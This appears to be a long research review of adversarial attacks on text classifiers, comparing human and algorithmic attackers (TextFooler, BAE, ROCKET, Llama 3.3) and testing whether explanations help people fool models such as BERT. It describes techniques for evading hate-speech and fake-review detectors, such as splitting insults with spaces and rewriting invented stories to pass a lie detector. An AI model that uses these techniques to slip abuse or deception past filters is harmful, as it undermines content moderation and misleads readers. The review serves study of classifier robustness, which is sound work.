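It would be wrong to conclude that 28% of the attacked texts had changed their label, because readers also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unaltered texts. A rough correction is possible. Let $v$ be the share of attacked texts that kept their label, and suppose people read those as accurately as unaltered texts. If all the others had clearly switched to the opposite label, readers would give them the old label only 11.2% of the time, so

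$$0.719 = 0.888\,v + 0.112\,(1 - v)$$

which gives $v \approx 0.78$. If the others were merely muddled and readers had to guess, 0.5 replaces 0.112 and $v$ falls to about 0.56. On these assumptions, somewhere between 56% and 78% of the flips kept the correct label. The same calculation gives 93% to 96% for TextFooler and only 14% to 57% for BAE, whose replacements need not be synonyms.

TextFooler looks much better here than in the study by Morris and colleagues, mainly because a text can keep its label even when its meaning changes. When Dyrmishi and colleagues asked participants to compare attacked texts with their originals, TextFooler scored 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning, on a scale starting at 1. This is a middling result, similar to the earlier one. Most of its flips on reviews are therefore real mistakes by the classifier, even though the meaning of the text has changed somewhat.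 I don't expect this to hold for a task such as fact-checking, where changing one word can make a true claim false.

Participants suspected 60.3% of the attacked texts, though being asked about computer alterations probably made them more watchful than ordinary readers. In the texts they suspected, they found 45.3% of the altered words. In a later part of the questionnaire, which told them how many words to look for, they found 52.4%. They suspected 44.6% of the attacked texts in which they saw grammatical errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none, perhaps because they expect people to make mistakes. Clarity of meaning made a much bigger difference, as they suspected 86.8% of the least clear texts and 25.5% of the clearest.

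### Degrees of suspicion

*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) used a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it), because a yes-or-no question treats a text with one likely typing error the same as a text full of nonsense. The study used short film reviews, both unaltered and attacked with TextFooler, BAE, the genetic attack and a method that introduces misspellings. Unaltered reviews averaged 2.05, compared with 2.23 for the genetic attack, 2.24 for TextFooler, 2.55 for the misspellings and 2.68 for BAE.

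In all, 27% of the attacked texts were rated 4 or 5, far below the 60.3% in the earlier survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Tonni and colleagues note that the figure rises to around 70% if every rating above 1 counts as suspicion. This doesn't reconcile the two studies, because 61% of the unaltered reviews also count as suspicious under that rule. The gap between attacked and unaltered texts is 10 percentage points under either rule, compared with 39 in the earlier survey. BAE and TextFooler also rank in opposite orders in the two studies, and Tonni and colleagues could not explain why.

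Readers often disagree, too. Of 315 sentences that three people rated, only 43 got the same rating from all three. Standard measures of overlap with the original barely correlated with suspicion, so staying close to the original wording isn't enough to avoid suspicion.

The researchers also trained a regression model to predict the human ratings. It averages the predictions of two models: a BERT model that reads the text, and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that uses 322 numerical features, including a rating from GPT-4. The averaged predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the human ratings. The researchers then added the regression model to TextFooler as a filter that rejects any edit with a predicted rating above 2.5.

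They tried the filter on 23 reviews for which TextFooler had produced especially suspicious versions. In 18 of them, most of the five judges thought the filtered version looked more like human writing. The average rating fell from 2.61 to 2.26, about the same as TextFooler's rating on a typical review. The filter repaired some of the worst cases, but the test provides no evidence that it would improve the rest.

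In November 2025 the same team looked at which edits strike readers as odd. For *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025), they used TextFooler on a classifier that guesses a reviewer's gender from a Trustpilot review. Judges saw each original beside its attacked version and rated the pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The study concentrated on three kinds of edit:

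- changed names, such as "china" (the country) becoming "porcelain"
- words in the wrong grammatical form, such as "technician" for "technical"
- foreign words, such as the French "lois" for "bill"

Of the three factors, only changed names had a statistically significant effect on the ratings. Examples with changed names averaged 3.12, compared with 2.82 overall. Together, the three factors explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings, so most of what bothers readers has other causes.

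Filters against these edits improved the ratings of 247 of the 449 texts that judges had rated 4 or 5. The overall average improved from 2.82 to 2.54, but this figure uses the new version of a text only where it was rated better, and the old version otherwise. Some of the improvement would probably have appeared without any filter, because the team selected texts with bad ratings, and such texts tend to get milder ratings the second time.

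### Does an attacker need to hide the edit?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that much of this concern is misplaced. Someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and have the target understand the message. Splitting an insult with a space, as in "foo lish", does both, and it doesn't matter that everyone can see the trick. Chen and colleagues therefore give priority to fooling the detector, preserving the harmful message and using few queries over making small edits and keeping the text fluent.

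The ROCKET attack uses edits that need no expertise. It inserts spaces and stray characters, swaps or deletes letters, and adds harmless words such as "peace". It has access only to the filter's decisions. On a set of tweets with hateful or offensive language, ROCKET succeeded 72.4% of the time with an average of 18.5 queries, while TextFooler succeeded 10.4% of the time with an average of 78. DeepWordBug, an older attack that misspells words, reached 85.4% in its stronger setting. On one collection of spam emails, however, ROCKET succeeded only 1.1% of the time, and no attack in the comparison exceeded 2.2%.

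Dyrmishi and colleagues reply in effect that fake news, phishing and spam must still convince a human after passing the filter. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, so the disagreement is mostly about which attacker to study. A writer of fake reviews has to avoid suspicion, unlike someone posting abuse. Both need the text to keep its correct label, because the abuser, for example, still needs the message to be insulting.

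### When the correct label changes too

A flip is evidence of a fault in the classifier only if the original label is still correct for the edited text. If an edit turns praise into a complaint, the classifier should change its prediction. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, warns that such an edit defeats the purpose of an adversarial example. If an edit garbles the text so badly that readers can only guess at the label, there is no correct label to check the prediction against. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2025), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, want adversarial test sets to consist of items that people get right and models get wrong.

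A search for flips also fails to detect errors where the prediction should change but doesn't. If an attack replaces "riveting" with "baffling" and the classifier still predicts "positive", the classifier may have missed a real change in meaning, but the result is recorded only as a failed attack.

Invalid flips can harm a model when developers use them for adversarial training, because the edited text keeps its old label even if that label is now wrong. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to BERT's training data, and the model's accuracy on ordinary film reviews fell slightly. Adding 825 examples from the stricter attack raised accuracy slightly. Neither set made the model significantly harder to fool, which contradicts the improvement Jin and colleagues reported.

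## How do people's attacks compare with those of algorithms?

A person attacking a classifier can judge whether the edited text still means the same thing, which an algorithm can only estimate. But people are slow and can't try thousands of substitutions. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, gave people and four algorithms the same film reviews to attack.

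### Film reviews, one word at a time

Forty-three crowdworkers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that classified 93.8% of film reviews correctly. In practice exercises, 80% of the misleading reviews they wrote from scratch fooled the model, as did 86% of the existing reviews in which they replaced words without having to preserve the meaning. In the main exercise, they could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they had to preserve meaning and grammar. They flipped the prediction for only 48.8% of 170 reviews, and researchers with experience in language processing flipped even fewer.

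After each change, the workers saw the new prediction and the classifier's confidence. The screen also coloured each word by its saliency, computed by replacing the word with a placeholder instead of deleting it. Workers could switch the colours off, but because the colours were available, the results can't show how well people do without an explanation.

A separate group rated the sentiment of every edited review from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Mozes and colleagues counted the sentiment as kept if the average rating was on the same side of 3 as the original label. Multiplying the share of reviews flipped by the share of those flips that kept the sentiment gives a rough rate of valid flips:

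| Attacker | Reviews flipped | Flips that kept the sentiment | Flipped with sentiment kept | Average queries for such a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| Genetic attack (a faster version) | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |

The products are approximate because the researchers left out texts with an average rating of exactly 3. Even so, people clearly come last, although preserving meaning was expected to be their strength. When they failed to flip the prediction, the edited review kept its sentiment 90% of the time, compared with 58% when they succeeded. Many of their successes therefore came from changing the review's sentiment. The workers had live feedback on the prediction but none on how another reader would interpret the new version.

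TextFooler's 92% includes edits that kept the sentiment but not the meaning. In a review that called a film one of the "dullest" ever, TextFooler changed that word to "neatest". A worker attacking the same review changed "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind". Both versions fooled the classifier, and readers still found both strongly negative, but neither is a good paraphrase.

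On other measures of quality, people did about as well as the algorithms. Among flips that kept the sentiment, human edits lowered the naturalness rating (out of 5) by 0.50 points and TextFooler's lowered it by 0.67, a difference that was not statistically significant. A grammar checker found more errors than in the original in 34.7% of human-edited reviews, compared with 22.4% for SememePSO, 56.5% for TextFooler and 92.4% for BAE.

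### How cheap is a human attack?

Mozes and colleagues emphasise that people needed about 11 queries for a valid flip, while SememePSO needed nearly 141,000. On a platform that allows 50 submissions, a person could still make a serious attempt, but most of these algorithms would run out of queries.

However, the human figure leaves out the queries the interface used to compute the saliency colours, whereas TextFooler's 515 queries include its own ranking of the words. For a 200-word review, the colours take about 200 queries even if the interface scores the words only once. Counting them would reduce the human advantage over TextFooler from nearly fiftyfold to two- or threefold. An attacker could avoid these queries by working without the colours, but the study didn't measure how many queries the attack would then take.

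People were also slow. The workers took 111 minutes on average to complete the main exercise of four reviews, or about 28 minutes per review. Since 28% of reviews ended in a valid flip, each valid flip took about 100 minutes of work. The times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 120 minutes, so some workers probably took breaks.

Mozes and colleagues point out that comparing success rates alone is unfair to people, because nobody can try thousands of versions of a review. They suggest limiting algorithms to the number of attempts that people get.

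### Which words did people change?

A follow-up study, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), looked for habits in the human attacks. It used only the edited reviews that had kept their sentiment, whether or not they had fooled the classifier.

People chose more common words as replacements than the algorithms did. TextFooler typically replaced a word with one that was about 12 times rarer in the classifier's training data, while people's replacements were only about 1.8 times rarer. Rare words are a weak point because the classifier has seen few examples of them, but people mostly didn't use them. Measured by distance between word embeddings, people's replacements were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of every algorithm except the genetic attack.

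Of the words that people replaced, 22.9% expressed a sentiment, compared with between 16.5% and 21.8% for the algorithms. These differences are small, and only the one with BAE was statistically significant. People also tended to edit the beginning and end of a review. Their first few edits changed the classifier's confidence the most, and edits after about the sixth had much less effect.

The follow-up also tested whether people had focused on high-saliency words. The correlation between a word's saliency and how late a worker changed it was −0.05, so workers changed highlighted words hardly any earlier than others. The average saliency of the changed words had a correlation of 0.26 with success, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in success. The correlation between the saliency of the words changed in one step and the resulting fall in confidence was 0.12.

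The positive correlations would be likely even if every worker had switched the colours off, though Mozes and colleagues take them as a sign that people tend to use saliency. Changing a high-saliency word tends to lower the classifier's confidence, whatever the worker's reason for choosing it. People attacking a sentiment classifier would also choose words such as "dreadful" without being told to.

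The researchers say they cannot be certain that the workers used the colours. An experiment to test whether highlights help needs a comparison group that attacks the same classifier without the highlights.

### People and a language model with ten attempts each

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to comparing people and an algorithm on equal terms. People and Llama 3.3, an open language model, rewrote short personal stories to fool a lie detector. The detector was a ModernBERT classifier trained to separate true stories from invented ones, and it was right 78% of the time. Both had up to ten attempts per story, could rephrase the whole text, and saw the predicted label and the confidence after each attempt. Neither saw an explanation, so the human attacks were unguided.

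As with the hotel reviews, an edit keeps the correct label as long as the events stay the same. The success rates depended heavily on the direction of the attack:

| Task | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Over both tasks together, people succeeded 52% of the time and the model 54%, but these averages hide large differences. The model would be very effective at helping a writer of fake reviews pass invented text off as genuine, but useless for getting a truthful statement flagged as a lie. TextFooler showed the opposite pattern in Jin and colleagues' test on fake news, where making real news look fake was easier than the reverse. A success rate for humans or algorithms is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task and the direction of the attack.

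Much of the model's success came from its ordinary way of writing. When the researchers asked it to paraphrase invented stories, without mentioning lies or a classifier, 35.4% of them passed as true on the first attempt. Telling it to fool the classifier raised that rate to 53.8%. With true stories, a plain paraphrase changed the classifier's label for 0.8%, and a deliberate attack changed none on the first attempt. The model's rewrites had similar features whether it was asked to make stories look true or invented, such as fewer words about thinking and more complex sentences. People adjusted their writing to the goal, using fewer words about thinking to make a story look true and more to make it look invented.

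Pfründer and colleagues suggest that the model has no representation of the cues that mark a lie, possibly because developers train such models to be honest. Other explanations are possible because the study attacked only one classifier. Two other open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, also had difficulty making true stories look invented, so the weakness isn't limited to Llama. But all three ran without a reasoning mode or worked examples, and the strongest models of late 2026 might well do better.

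People needed 46% more attempts than the language model to reach their largest drop in the classifier's confidence. So people need fewer queries than search algorithms but not fewer than language models, which can also produce a fluent rewrite in one go.

The human rewrites also preserved the meaning less well than the model's. Independent raters scored from 1 to 5 how realistically each story followed from a summary of the original. The originals averaged 3.56, the model's rewrites 3.66 and the human ones 3.15. Before calculating the success rates above, Pfründer and colleagues removed the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites but none of the model's. If all 70 count as failures, the human success rate falls from 52% to 40%. This correction is harsh, because the researchers chose the number to bring the human average closer to that of the originals and did not judge each rewrite separately.

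The result fits the film-review study, in which 58% of human flips kept the original sentiment, compared with at least 82% for every algorithm. Pfründer and colleagues describe that study as showing that human edits more often stayed valid, but these figures contradict this.

### Experts against an algorithm's rules

Crowdworkers may not be the best human attackers. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) recruited 26 people who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. These experts searched for search-and-replace rules, such as changing "movie" to "film", that preserve the meaning but make a model fail on many texts at once. One model classified the sentiment of film reviews and the other answered multiple-choice questions about pictures. The experts could submit up to ten rules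 per model. They saw immediately how many mistakes each rule caused but had no explanation of the predictions.

The competing algorithm paraphrases each text by translating it into Portuguese or French and back, and keeps the paraphrases that flip the prediction. It turns the differences into general rules, discards rules that often change the meaning, and selects a set that flips the predictions for as many texts as possible. The same experts then reviewed 20 of its rules for each model and accepted those they thought preserved meaning. They accepted about 17 for sentiment but only about 9 for the picture questions, so the algorithm's own check on meaning was far from reliable.

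| Share of correct predictions flipped | Experts' own rules | Algorithm's rules, vetted by experts | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3.3% | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| Picture questions | 3.0% | 14.2% | 15.7% |

Experts also vetted rules faster than they invented them, taking 5.4 minutes versus 12.9 for film reviews and 10.1 versus 16.9 for picture questions, not counting the computer's time. The task especially suits an algorithm because a rule's value depends on how it performs across thousands of texts, which people can only guess at without a program. The researchers had told the experts they could finish in about 15 minutes, so more time might have narrowed the gap between their rules and the algorithm's.

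On single texts, the results were much closer. Crowdworkers had ten attempts to reword a review sentence so that the prediction flipped, and other workers judged whether the meaning stayed the same. People produced a valid flip 25% of the time, and the algorithm's best paraphrase did so 26% of the time. They often succeeded on different texts, so at least one succeeded in 41% of cases. The algorithm made small changes, such as "They are" to "They're", while people restructured whole sentences.

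### Letting the machine propose and a person choose

People and algorithms find different faults, so it makes sense to combine them. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a simple way of doing this on the same sentences. A person chose from the algorithm's five best paraphrases the one closest in meaning to the original. This raised the rate of valid flips from 26% to 33% for film reviews and from 36% to 45% for questions about pictures. The person only had to recognise a good paraphrase, which is easier than writing one that also fools the model.

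*Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) describes a prototype that gives the person more control. In one mode, an algorithm selects up to five words and lists possible substitutes, and the person can choose from the lists or type something else. In another, the person edits freely while the screen highlights important words. For a film review that mentioned Pabst Blue Ribbon beer, the algorithm PWWS produced "Pabst disconsolate Ribbon". A person attacked the same word but wrote "Pabst cheap beer", which also flipped the prediction.

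The two researchers who designed the system also made all 532 examples and rated their quality, so the evidence is weak. Purely manual attacks had the lowest success rate. The hybrid modes succeeded almost as often as the automated one and produced more natural text. The researchers had planned a study with about 54 participants, but the page for the first researcher, Wencong You, in the ACL Anthology of language-processing papers lists no later report of it.

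*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) describes the largest hybrid effort among these studies, a search for errors in a German hate-speech classifier. Seven trained annotators first wrote new texts without guidance, and the classifier got 41.3% of them wrong. In a later round, the classifier was run on a million sentences from German newspapers and flagged 8,056 as hate speech. Annotators checked 3,227 of these and found that nearly all were harmless and had therefore been misclassified. None of these are adversarial examples in the strict sense, but the work was divided in the same way, with an algorithm searching for candidates and people judging them.

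The newspaper search found errors with little effort, but almost all were harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly labelled as hate speech. After Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 of these sentences to the training data, the share of direct threats that the classifier recognised fell from 93.6% to 66.5%. When the 800 added examples came from all four rounds, including those that people had written themselves, the share fell only to 86.5%.

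## Do explanations help people fool a classifier?

Unlike the film-review study, Arora and colleagues' hotel-review experiment compared people who were given an explanation with people who were not. The researchers then took the explanations away.

An explanation can guide people's edits while they can see it, and it can also teach them something about the classifier that they can use later. An attacker who can compute a new explanation for every text needs only the guidance, but a developer who wants to know how a model behaves in general needs to learn from the explanations.

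### The experiment

The 173 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each spent about 90 minutes on 30 reviews. They attacked either BERT or a logistic regression, a linear model like the three-word detector. Since people do little better than chance at spotting these fake reviews, few participants would have had reliable ideas of their own about how to tell them from real ones.

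For each review, the participant first guessed whether the classifier had labelled it genuine or fake. The screen then showed the answer, and the participant had three minutes to lower the classifier's confidence by editing the review. The exercise ended early if the prediction flipped. During the 20 training reviews, participants in the explanation groups also saw highlights, which changed as they edited. During the 10 test reviews, they saw only the prediction and the confidence. One test review followed every two training reviews, so participants didn't have to remember what they had learned for long.

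Participants were split into seven groups of about 25 people. Two groups, one attacking the linear model and one attacking BERT, worked without explanations. A third group attacked the linear model and saw its coefficients as highlights. The other four groups attacked BERT with different explanations. One saw highlights from LIME, one saw highlights from integrated gradients, and one saw highlights from a linear student model trained to imitate BERT. The last saw the student's highlights plus its list of 40 global cue words. Every group could try out ideas on the classifier, and participants made about 7.5 edits per review.

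Everyone trained on the same reviews, but each group contained five cohorts with different test reviews. Arora and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each explanation with a regression:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{treatment}}\, x_{\text{treatment}} + \alpha_{\text{cohort}}\, x_{\text{cohort}}$$

$y$ is an outcome such as the share of reviews flipped, $\beta_{\text{treatment}}$ is the effect of an explanation relative to the unguided group, and $\alpha_{\text{cohort}}$ adjusts for some cohorts having harder reviews than others.

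### Attacks on BERT

The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Confidence reductions are in percentage points.

| Explanation in training | Flips, training | Confidence reduction, training | Flips, test | Confidence reduction, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% (11.6–18.8) | 10.7 (8.6–12.8) | 12.4% (7.6–18.1) | 9.2 (6.6–11.9) |
| LIME | 14.4% (10.5–19.5) | 10.2 (8.2–12.3) | 7.7% (4.4–11.3) | 6.1 (4.1–8.2) |
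| Integrated gradients | 23.6% (19.4–28.0) | 16.5 (14.0–19.2) | 13.6% (8.2–19.3) | 10.4 (7.7–13.3) |
| Student coefficients | 32.2% (27.1–37.3) | 22.6 (19.7–25.6) | 21.3% (15.7–27.4) | 14.9 (11.6–18.4) |
| Student coefficients and cue words | 40.6% (32.0–49.6) | 29.9 (26.8–33.0) | 31.6% (23.2–40.8) | 23.6 (19.7–27.6) |

Every explanation except LIME helped people fool the classifier while it was visible. According to the regression, integrated gradients added 8.8 percentage points to the flip rate, the student's coefficients added 17.1, and the coefficients with cue words added 25.6. All three effects were significant at the 0.05 level, as were the corresponding gains in confidence reduction.

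Only the group with cue words kept a clear advantage at test. Its members flipped about three of the ten test reviews, compared with about one in the unguided group, a difference of 18.7 percentage points (interval 10.8 to 26.6). They also reduced the classifier's confidence by 14.3 points more (8.7 to 19.9). The benefit of integrated gradients disappeared. People who had trained with LIME flipped fewer test reviews than the unguided group, but the difference could easily be chance.

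The evidence for the student's coefficients without the cue words is borderline. Arora and colleagues write that they also helped at test, but the estimated gains in the regression, 7.3 points for flips (−0.8 to 15.4) and 5.0 for confidence reduction (−0.7 to 10.7), are significant only at the looser 0.1 level. The evidence for lasting learning therefore comes mainly from the cue words. Arora and colleagues report no direct test of whether adding the words improved on the coefficients alone. However, the two estimated effects on test flips differ by about 11 points, and the regression's margin of error for comparing two groups is about 8, so the improvement is probably real.

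Even the best group failed to fool the classifier on most reviews. The film-review workers flipped the prediction more often, on 48.8% of reviews, but they spent about 28 minutes on each review instead of three.

### A complete explanation that taught very little

The linear model's coefficients describe its behaviour completely, so they should be the best case for an explanation. While they were visible, they raised the flip rate from 8.2% to 36.7% and the average confidence reduction from 8.0 to 21.3 points. At test, the group that had trained with them flipped 16.0% of reviews, compared with 15.0% for the unguided group.

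The coefficients may have had a small effect on the test-phase confidence reductions, which averaged 8.9 points (7.2 to 10.6) with them and 5.9 (4.3 to 7.8) without. This difference is described as significant at the 0.05 level in the paper's text, but in its regression table the effect is significant only at 0.1, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0. It is safer to rely on the table, since an interval that includes zero doesn't meet the 0.05 standard.

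The unguided group's flip rate nearly doubled between training and test, although its members received no explanations. They may have improved with practice, or the test reviews may have been easier. The change in a group's flip rate from training to test is therefore a poor measure of what the group learned, and comparing its rate with the unguided group's in the same phase is much more informative.

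Inaccurate highlights can't explain why the linear group learned so little. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that even when people are looking at an accurate explanation, they may not be able to predict a classifier's decisions. They showed 200 people synthetic time series with a heatmap meant to mark the part a simulated classifier used, and asked them to predict its decisions. The heatmap overlapped the correct part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People did worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some people predicted well above chance, and some of those who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used.

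For the linear model, the more likely obstacle is the number of words in its vocabulary. Each word has its own coefficient, but the highlights show only the coefficients of words in the current review, and the next review contains many others. Participants attacking the linear model never got a list of its most important words, so we can't tell from the experiment whether such a list would have helped them during the test, as it helped the people attacking BERT.

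### Guidance against learning in other studies

The same pattern appeared in a much larger experiment with pictures. For *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024), 1,200 people tried to tell apart three similar species of wild bee. They labelled ten photographs alone, ten with help from a classifier and ten more alone. Their accuracy rose while they had help and then fell back to about where it had started. Two of the six groups saw only the classifier's answer, with or without its confidence, and did about as well as the four that also saw an explanation. But when the classifier was wrong, people who saw only its answer agreed with it 47% of the time, while the two groups shown similar training photographs as explanations agreed 63% and 69% of the time. The other two types of explanation had no such effect.

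*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used the same hotel reviews as Arora and colleagues, but asked people to spot the fake ones rather than fool a classifier. Some participants first took a tutorial, either written guidelines or example reviews with highlights. With no further help, they reached only about 60% accuracy. Live assistance, such as highlights on the review they were judging, raised accuracy above 70%.

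The word "Chicago" in the paper's title is an example of why these cues are hard to learn. The reviews are of hotels in Chicago, and the word is a sign of a fake because people who only imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places. Highlighting the word doesn't explain this, so the cue looks arbitrary. Lai and colleagues also found that tutorials and explanations from a simple linear model helped people more than those from BERT, although BERT was the more accurate classifier. This fits the success of the student model, even though the task was different.

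### Did people follow the highlights?

Participants in the hotel-review experiment clearly paid attention to the highlights. Arora and colleagues measured how often an edit changed one of the 20% of words with the strongest highlighting. Random edits would do so about 20% of the time. Participants' edits did so between 32% and 49% of the time, depending on the explanation and on whether the edit was a deletion or a substitution. Their first edits to a review did so between 43% and 67% of the time.

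LIME failed even though its group followed the highlights most closely when starting on a review. In that group, 67.2% of first substitutions changed a strongly highlighted word, compared with 50.8% for integrated gradients and 47.1% for the student's coefficients. Edits to the words LIME highlighted contributed less to reducing BERT's confidence than edits to the words highlighted by the other two methods.

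The 20% benchmark probably exaggerates the influence of the highlights, since people don't choose words at random even without help. An unguided attacker may well replace "My husband and I" before touching "the". A better benchmark would be how often the unguided group edited the same words, which Arora and colleagues don't report.

The use of cue words is better evidence of learning, because people kept using them after the list was gone. Cue words appeared in 17.1% of insertions during training and 18.2% at test. They also made up 21.2% of deletions during training and 17.3% at test.

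### Why a rough imitation taught more than local explanations

The student model approximates BERT only crudely. It disagrees with BERT on nearly 12% of the reviews and gives each word a fixed weight regardless of context. LIME and integrated gradients instead explain BERT's prediction on the review the participant is editing, so one might expect them to be more useful.

A fixed weight is easier to learn, however, because if the student counts "husband" towards "fake", the word has the same colour in every review. LIME fits a new model to each version of a text from random deletions, so its scores can change even when the text does not. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) ran LIME five times on the same texts. The agreement between runs was 0.136, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.695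 for SHAP. The hotel-review interface updated the explanation as participants edited, so some of the changes the LIME group saw may have been noise rather than effects of the edits.

Attackers can also use a list of global cue words to find words to add, whereas highlights only rate the words already in a review. For example, an attacker who knows that "floor" counts towards "genuine" in the three-word detector can add it to a fake review that never mentioned it. There are also theoretical reasons why a score for one word may not predict the effect of a rewrite.

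Finally, the 40 words stayed the same throughout training, while the highlighted words changed with every review. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the fixed list rather than the student model. The researchers could have tested this by showing participants a similar list made by averaging LIME or integrated gradients scores over thousands of reviews. They didn't, so the experiment doesn't show that a student model is the best source of global cues.

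Format alone can't explain the results, because the group with only the student's coefficients saw highlights, just as the LIME group did, but flipped more than twice as many training reviews. The student's weights were a better guide to which edits would work on BERT.

The student's explanations also required BERT to label thousands of extra reviews first, which a developer can arrange but an attacker limited to 50 submissions cannot. Once trained, the student can explain any number of reviews without further queries to BERT.

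### Why people did not get better at predicting the classifier

Before the editing experiment, researchers had mostly tested explanations by simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output on new texts. No explanation significantly changed simulatability in the hotel-review experiment. Participants guessed BERT's prediction correctly 57.1% of the time without an explanation and between 55.7% and 60.5% of the time with one. For the linear model, they were correct 53.1% of the time without an explanation and 54.5% of the time when shown its coefficients.

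These scores are about what people would get if they knew nothing about the classifier. Suppose someone judges whether the review is really fake, with the usual human accuracy of about 60%, and assumes that BERT, which is right 89.8% of the time, agrees. If their mistakes are unrelated to BERT's, they will match its prediction when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.6 \times 0.898 + 0.4 \times 0.102 \approx 0.58$$

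Arora and colleagues argue that predicting an output is harder than lowering it, because a prediction depends on how all the cues combine. With the three-word detector, for example, someone who has learned only that "luxury" counts towards "fake" can lower the score of any review containing the word by deleting it. But they would wrongly expect the detector to label a review containing "luxury" and "floor" as fake. Its score is −0.3 + 0.9 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the detector labels it genuine.

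The measure may also have hidden some learning. Participants made every guess before seeing the explanation for that review, and Arora and colleagues pooled the guesses from training and test. The average therefore includes early guesses by people who had seen few or no explanations.

The flat result agrees with *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), the main earlier study of this question. It tested 32 students, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics, on two tasks. In forward simulation, a student studied 16 examples of the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output on new texts. The student then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In counterfactual simulation, the student saw a text and the classifier's prediction for it, and predicted the classifier's output for an edited version, first without and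 then with an explanation of the original prediction.

For film reviews, average accuracy before any explanation was 62.7%. LIME raised it by 1.0 percentage point, and the other four methods changed it by between −1.9 and +3.8 points. None of these changes was significant, but the margins of error were between 9 and 13 points, so Hase and Bansal could easily have missed a moderate benefit. They found that LIME helped with predictions about people's incomes from a table of facts (+11.3 points), and that a method based on similar examples helped with counterfactual simulation (+9.5 points). These were two significant results among 20 overlapping comparisons, and we would expect about one by chance alone.

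One of their test items shows how an explanation can fail to help people predict a classifier's response. The classifier labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and students had to predict its label for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The label changed to negative. Anchor, a method that gives a rule for when a prediction holds, gave the presence of "bittersweet" as its rule, which implies nothing about a version without the word. LIME gave tiny weights to five words, including the three that changed, so its reader would expect the prediction to stay the same. Only 7 of the 13 answers given after seeing an explanation were correct.

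Some students told Hase and Bansal that they had trouble remembering during the test what they had learned earlier. Partly for this reason, Arora and colleagues mixed training and test reviews, and they also let people query the classifier. Simulatability still didn't improve, so poor memory between phases is a less convincing explanation of the earlier result.

Schoenegger and colleagues adapted the forward task to detectors of machine-written text, where the cues are as obscure as in fake reviews. Each of their 36 participants saw one kind of explanation. Accuracy at predicting the detectors fell significantly after LIME, from 74.1% to 64.4%. Small gains after SHAP (75.5% to 77.8%) and Anchor (69.4% to 69.9%) were not significant. The study had no group that looked at the examples again without explanations, so it can't isolate the effect of any one method, but LIME did worst of the three.

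The participants nevertheless rated LIME the most useful of the three. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that high ratings were correlated with correct predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer altered questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The fact that users like an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it will help them predict or attack a model.

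### How far does the hotel-review result extend?

The experiment covers one task with unusual data. Crowdworkers wrote the fake reviews about hotels they were only asked to imagine, and the reviews cover just 20 hotels in one city. Single words such as "Chicago" may therefore be more revealing than they would be in fake reviews written by professionals. A short list of words would also be less useful against a classifier that depends more on context, and the experiment included no model newer than BERT.

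The groups were small, but the effect of the cue words at test is large enough that this does not seriously undermine it. Group size matters more for the weaker results. For integrated gradients at test, the interval runs from −6.7 to 9.1 points, so the lasting effect could be either useful or harmful.

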